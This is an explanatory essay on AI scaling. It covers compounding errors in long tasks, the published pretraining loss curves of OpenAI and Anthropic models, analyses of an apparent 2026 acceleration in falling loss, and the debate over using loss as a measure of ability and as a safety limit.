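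The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues used a deliberately simple task to test what happens in practice. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning.

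They tested four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and three Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, telling them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models kept the correct total for many more turns, with no sign that the benefit of size was shrinking, although three or four sizes per family are too few to establish a law. But even the best model's accuracy fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. If it had stayed 99 percent accurate on each turn, that drop would have taken 69 turns.

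The steps were therefore not independent. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues altered the record of a model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors the record contained, the more the model made at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect up to that turn when the record was error-free, but they too got worse when it contained errors. Larger size thus prevented the decline caused by a long record, but not the tendency to make more errors after earlier ones, which janus had described in GPT-3 in 2021.

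Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem. The Qwen3 reasoning models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues gave leading models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, the accuracies per step would be 99.99, 99.95 and 99.81 percent, differences that would be almost invisible on a test of single steps.

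The task is artificial, and success on it doesn't guarantee success on real projects, where a model must also choose what to do. Errors can also matter less on real projects, because a model can fix its code after a test fails. The assumption that errors are independent underestimates success in that case, and overestimates it when one error makes others more likely.

Compounding also doesn't remove the problem of a small exponent. For an accurate model, the formula is close to H = 0.69/e, where e is the error rate per step, so doubling the task length requires halving the error rate. If the error rate fell in proportion to the reducible loss, with an exponent of 0.155, each doubling would require about 90 times as much compute. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, each doubling would take almost three years. Sinha and colleagues cite measurements by METR, an organization that evaluates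 AI models, in which the length of software tasks that leading models complete half the time doubled every seven months. Falling pretraining loss could explain growth this fast only if errors on these tasks fell much faster than the loss.

Reasoning is a more likely source of much of the growth. When it had to answer directly, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add even four numbers from the dictionary. R1, the version of the same model trained to reason, could add more than 100.

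## Loss measured on leading models after GPT-3

From 2023 until late 2026, OpenAI and its closest competitors published almost no loss figures for their largest models. Outsiders had to rely on one successful forecast, for GPT-4, and later on many rumors that pretraining was producing smaller improvements. OpenAI published a series of measurements in November 2026 and Anthropic followed in December, which makes it possible to compare the expectations of 2020 with the results.

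### The forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI described its forecast in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after training began, and without using any partial results from the run, the company predicted the loss that GPT-4 would have at the end. It based the prediction on smaller models trained in the same way, none of which used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The formula was a power law with a floor,

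L(C) = a·C^b + c,

where b is negative and c is the irreducible loss. The test text was code from OpenAI's own codebase, which the company had kept out of training. GPT-4's final loss came out very close to the curve.

Ord estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. If so, GPT-4 used about 65 times as much compute as GPT-3, and the runs behind the forecast used less than a hundredth as much as GPT-3. The forecast was therefore accurate across the whole range in which Kaplan and colleagues had expected their equations to conflict. It is also better evidence than GPT-3's loss falling on the line, because OpenAI made its prediction in advance.

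The successful prediction of GPT-4's loss did not confirm the plain power law of 2020, because the formula included a floor and OpenAI had changed its training methods and test text. Extending the GPT-3 line to GPT-4's compute gives a loss of 1.42 nats on GPT-3's mix of text, but OpenAI published no measurement to compare with it. The report also omits the constants a, b and c, and scales its compute axis so that GPT-4 equals 1. Outsiders could therefore learn that a smooth formula still predicted the loss, but not how much further the loss could fall.

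OpenAI made a similar forecast for part of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Most of the predictions were good, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group of problems. On another test, Hindsight Neglect, larger models had scored worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI concluded that some abilities remained hard to predict.

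### Reports of a slowdown

The November 2024 Bloomberg story that Sumner and Branwen discussed was one of several. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that month that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In December, *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (Lee, 2024) described a year in which leading companies released smaller models with surprisingly strong performance, but no bigger models that were dramatically better than the best existing ones.

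These reports did not include loss figures, so readers could not tell from them which of Branwen's explanations for a disappointing model applied. Lee's observation is at least as consistent with a modest increase in compute as with a departure from the power law, because a company that releases a smaller model has not tested how a much larger one would perform.

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, also known as Orion, its largest model to that point. According to a summary by the machine-learning software company Weights & Biases, the developers judged GPT-4.5 mainly by its loss on internal code rather than by public benchmarks. Models trained on most of the internet have often seen the benchmark questions, or close variants, so a higher score may only reflect memorization.

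OpenAI did not publish that loss at the time. Figures released in 2026 put it at about 0.876, compared with 0.91 for GPT-4, so the larger model did predict code better. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's compute, so it is unclear whether the loss fell as much as expected. With the 2020 exponent of 0.05, ten times GPT-4's compute would have lowered the loss to 0.81, while doubling the compute would have lowered it to about 0.876. But code may have a different exponent, and if the loss has a floor, the expected fall would be smaller.

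### OpenAI's series

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 base models, which had been pretrained but not trained further. All the losses were measured on the same held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. He acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. The last column of the table gives scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks into one number.

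| Model | Year | Loss | Perplexity | Ability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.90 | 2.5 | 127 |
| o1 | 2024 | 0.90 | 2.5 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.88 | 2.4 | 137 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.90 | 2.5 | 149 |
| Recent models | 2026 | below 0.8 | below 2.2 | |

These losses are not comparable with GPT-3's 1.73, because code is much more predictable than ordinary prose and the tokenizer is different.

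Pachocki links the falling loss to the models' capabilities. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, lists reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity among the areas that advanced as the loss fell. Lorica also reports that Pachocki expects a similar burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, perhaps as early as 2027. Labels on the chart connect achievements with specific models. In the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) guesses from these labels that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model that shared its pretraining, solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

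In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) takes the chart as confirmation of what he had been saying for a year, that pretraining had continued to improve but had become boring, while most of the attention went to training models to reason. The most recent models support him, but those in the middle of the series fit less well. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2's base model scored hardly better than the one OpenAI had trained for GPT-4 nearly three years before. Apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning, so the 2024 reports of a slowdown had some basis in OpenAI's base models.

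An analyst in 2025 who knew the losses of GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Suppose the analyst assumed that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4 and applied the Chinchilla exponent of about 0.155. The tenfold increase would then remove 30 percent of the reducible loss. Since the loss fell by 0.034, GPT-4's reducible loss would have been only 0.11 and the floor about 0.80, but OpenAI's models went below that within two years.

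This is the strongest evidence the series adds on the third premise. No model's loss can go below the floor, so the floor for this code can be no higher than the lowest loss measured on it. At least 0.11 of GPT-4's loss of 0.91 was therefore reducible, provided OpenAI gave every model the same amount of context. How much of the latest models' loss is reducible is unknown.

### The faster fall in 2026

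*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, plots OpenAI's losses against release dates and fits two straight lines, which meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. The analysis plots OpenAI's newest internal model but leaves it out of the fit.

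The factor of seven is less certain than the speed-up itself. The Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR gives a range of four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The earlier rate is so small that a slight change in it changes the ratio considerably. If the loss before 2026 had fallen by 0.032 per year instead of 0.022, the later rate would be only about five times as fast. The period of faster decline also covers less than ten months.

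From a level of about 0.9, OpenAI's loss fell by roughly 2.4 percent a year before the break and 17 percent a year after it. Neither rate matches the 7.7 percent a year that the 2020 exponent implies when compute grows fivefold a year. With the same exponent, compute would have to grow 1.6-fold a year to produce the first rate and about 45-fold a year to produce the second. The 45-fold figure is not a literal estimate, since the exponent for code is unknown. But it suggests that OpenAI greatly improved its methods as well as buying more compute, or that the measurements exaggerate the change.

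gw offers an undramatic explanation. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Around March 2026, close to the breakpoint, it finished a model known as Spud, which the company's president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated improvements together, and then made several quick scale-ups with computing capacity it already had. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 leave enough time for this, because outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months. gw does not claim that the story is definitely true, but considers it the null hypothesis and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

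Another possibility is that AI systems have begun to speed up the research, which is how many people explain a recent acceleration in the abilities of Anthropic's models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread started in 2024, nostalgebraist doubts this explanation. In public ECI scores, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the blogger asks why Anthropic's acceleration should not be the same change a year later. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 for anyone to credit them with OpenAI's speed-up.

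That argument is about ability and doesn't apply to OpenAI's loss, because models are trained to reason after pretraining, which leaves the base model's loss unchanged. For the loss, gw's explanation seems stronger so far, because it accounts for both the flat years and the sudden fall, while help from AI would account only for the fall. Both could be true, though, and the loss figures alone aren't enough to tell how much each contributed.

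### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the January 2020 paper and now chief science officer of Anthropic, published the pretraining losses of Anthropic's Claude models on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the curve runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models, and that its lowest point is the most capable system Anthropic uses internally. Anthropic measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so its curve can be compared with OpenAI's only in shape, and Kaplan warns against comparing their heights.

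METR updated its analysis after Kaplan's post. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. That pattern fits gw's account, in which a stall at one company made the later fall look more abrupt. It also weakens the case that the 2024 reports of a slowdown were evidence of a general limit, since Anthropic's loss was still falling during those years.

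According to Faisal, Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations, far less than outsiders had assumed. That upper bound is less than five times Ord's figure for GPT-4 and little more than 300 times GPT-3's compute. With an exponent of 0.05, five times the compute lowers the loss by only 7.7 percent, so better methods probably account for much of the recent progress.

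The disclosure also changes how far the 2020 forecasts have been tested. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, which would put it well over 10,000 times GPT-3's by now. If most of Anthropic's models were trained with much less compute than that, they are still within the two or three further orders of magnitude that Branwen allowed before harder diminishing returns.

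### Loss against date and loss against compute

The 2020 curves show loss against compute, while the new series show it against date. A new model's loss can be lower because the company used more compute, found a better method or chose better training text. Loss can also stay level for years because the company trained no larger model. A flat or steep stretch therefore does not show whether loss followed a power law in compute. Release dates make the series even harder to interpret because companies can build several products on one base model, and GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss.

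A change of tokenizer may also distort OpenAI's series. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for OpenAI's switch with GPT-4o from a tokenizer with about 100,000 possible tokens to one with about 200,000. A larger vocabulary allows longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If the average token in the test code became 3 percent longer, an equally good model would have a loss about 0.027 higher, which would cancel more than a year of improvement at the rate before 2026. An uncorrected switch could therefore have made the middle years look flatter than they were, but it could not have caused the fall two years later.

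Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be an artifact of the measurement. One of his criticisms is that OpenAI measured loss on code. Companies have trained their recent models with more emphasis on code, so the models may have improved more on this text than on text in general. OpenAI also admits that the amount of held-out data is small. Mowshowitz thinks an artifact is possible but unlikely. The small sample is probably a less serious problem than the emphasis on code, because all 13 models predicted the same code and much of the chance error cancels when one compares them.

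*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a LessWrong post by Ivanov from November 2026, provides some evidence against Ord's criticism. Ivanov measured the losses of open-weight models on three mixtures of text: web pages, code and miscellaneous material. The text was newer than any of the models' training data. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and Ivanov's conclusions about ability hardly changed with the choice of mixture. OpenAI's models could still differ from open ones, and even with a strong correlation, a sudden change in loss on code might not be equally large on other text. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the same 13 losses on ordinary prose.

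Differences in training text seriously complicate any comparison across years. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 operations. At that budget, the newer text made training 12 times more efficient, while the newer models and training methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. Patel and Han ranked their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, accepting noisier results, because the models had been trained on different text and they didn't want to rank them by loss on one fixed dataset. OpenAI's series does compare models by loss on a fixed dataset. It can show which models predict OpenAI's code best, but improvement on other text could be faster or slower.

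Raschka wrote that he would love to see the same data with training compute on the horizontal axis. OpenAI has not published such a plot, but Magic, a much smaller company, has published one for its own models. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) plots loss against compute for runs of four sizes under one recipe, using bits per byte of text to remove the effect of different tokenizers.

| Held-out text | About 10^21 operations | 10^22 | 10^23 | 10^24 |
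|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.246 | 0.222 | 0.202 | 0.194 |
| Research papers | 0.527 | 0.463 | 0.407 | 0.383 |
| Worked mathematics problems | 0.890 | 0.770 | 0.647 | 0.587 |

On code, the first two steps lower the loss by 10 and 9 percent, close to the 11 percent that the 2020 law gives for a tenfold increase, but the last step lowers it by only 4 percent. On research papers the falls are 12, 12 and 6 percent, and on mathematics 13, 16 and 9 percent. A floor on the loss would make the curves bend this way, but so would poorly chosen settings in the largest run. The steps may also be unequal, since Magic labels the runs only by order of magnitude. Four points per curve are too few to tell which explanation is right, and the largest run is only a few times bigger than GPT-3's. Still, these measurements bear on the first three premises, and they look more like the Chinchilla formula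 than a straight line.

Magic's results also show how much a change of method can lower the loss. On private code, its recipe matched DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about one forty-eighth of the compute. With an exponent of 0.05, that gain in efficiency would lower the loss by 18 percent at equal compute. OpenAI's loss fell by at least 12 percent from GPT-4's level to below 0.8, so in principle better methods could have produced the whole improvement with no increase in compute. Some of Magic's advantage comes from concentrating on coding and AI research and giving low priority to subjects such as local news, sports and facts about notable people.

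### The dispute over loss as a measure of ability

Pachocki bases his case for loss on the equivalence between prediction and compression. An ideal compression program uses −log₂ p bits for a token to which a model gave probability p, so with GPT-4's loss of 0.91 nats, the program could store the test code in about 1.3 bits per token. He thinks most AI techniques harness the intelligence that comes from training such a compressor on a very large amount of data. He proposes loss as a measure that companies could compare and use to set shared safety limits. A company would commit not to cross each limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behavior well enough.

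Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it misses much of what makes a finished model capable. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have losses between 0.902 and 0.904, yet their ability scores rise from 127 to 149. Faisal reports a similar pattern for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have nearly identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

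GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less, so a limit on loss set between the two would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound, because further training could make even a model with a higher loss much more capable.

This conclusion is compatible with the fourth premise, because the 2020 argument required lower loss to bring more ability but allowed for other sources of ability. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points above GPT-4o with a loss about 0.027 lower, and neither model had the kind of reasoning training that o1 and o3 received. This is only one pair of models, and they differed in other ways too, but the one with lower loss scored higher, as the enthusiasts expected. The scores of o1 and o3 show that improvement in AI products after 2020 is not automatically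 evidence for an argument about loss curves.

The timing supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's ability scores began to rise faster in 2024, while its loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI associates that acceleration with reasoning models, more reinforcement learning and more computation when models answer questions, all of which arrived within a few months. One of Epoch AI's four measures, based on a coding test that allows only five submissions and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. In early 2026 OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index showed a matching change in trend.

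METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a note on 5 December. As Techkoll summarizes it, models differ both in how well the base model predicts and in how effectively they use a long series of output tokens. Progress in using more tokens can raise benchmark scores even when the loss hardly changes, and the balance between the two has varied among OpenAI's models. The ability scores could then keep rising steadily while the main source of the gains changed. The explanation is a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less than its reports. If it is right, the faster fall in loss in 2026 did matter, but mostly by making up for slower gains elsewhere.

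Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, criticized Pachocki's chart on different grounds. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, he wrote that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's success on some programming problems was a partial exception, as were Finnveden's forecasts of average benchmark scores, which had held up for PaLM and roughly for GPT-4. But these forecasts concerned tests on which smaller models had already made measurable progress. Nobody had announced in advance the loss at which a model would solve a famous open problem in mathematics. Labels added to a chart afterwards can make the link between loss and ability look more predictable than it was.

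Ivanov tried to measure how much models improve without any change in loss. The data cover 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted an equation that predicts each finished model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date, and it accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight reasoning models.

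If the same held for closed models, a limit on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that this is far from certain, especially because companies under a real limit would put all their effort into whatever it did not cover. Kaplan shares this worry and expects a limit on pretraining to push companies toward smaller base models and heavier reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Companies might also find ways to raise the measured loss without making a model weaker. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing that letter, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, but it could be arbitrarily capable.

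The other half of Ivanov's estimate, that about half of the progress at the open frontier accompanied lower loss, is just as relevant to the fourth premise. Lower loss may not have caused that progress, since the companies whose models had the lowest losses may also have had the best methods for later training. Still, this is more direct evidence than anyone had in 2020, when GPT-3 was the largest model available and nobody could compare a series of finished models at equal loss.
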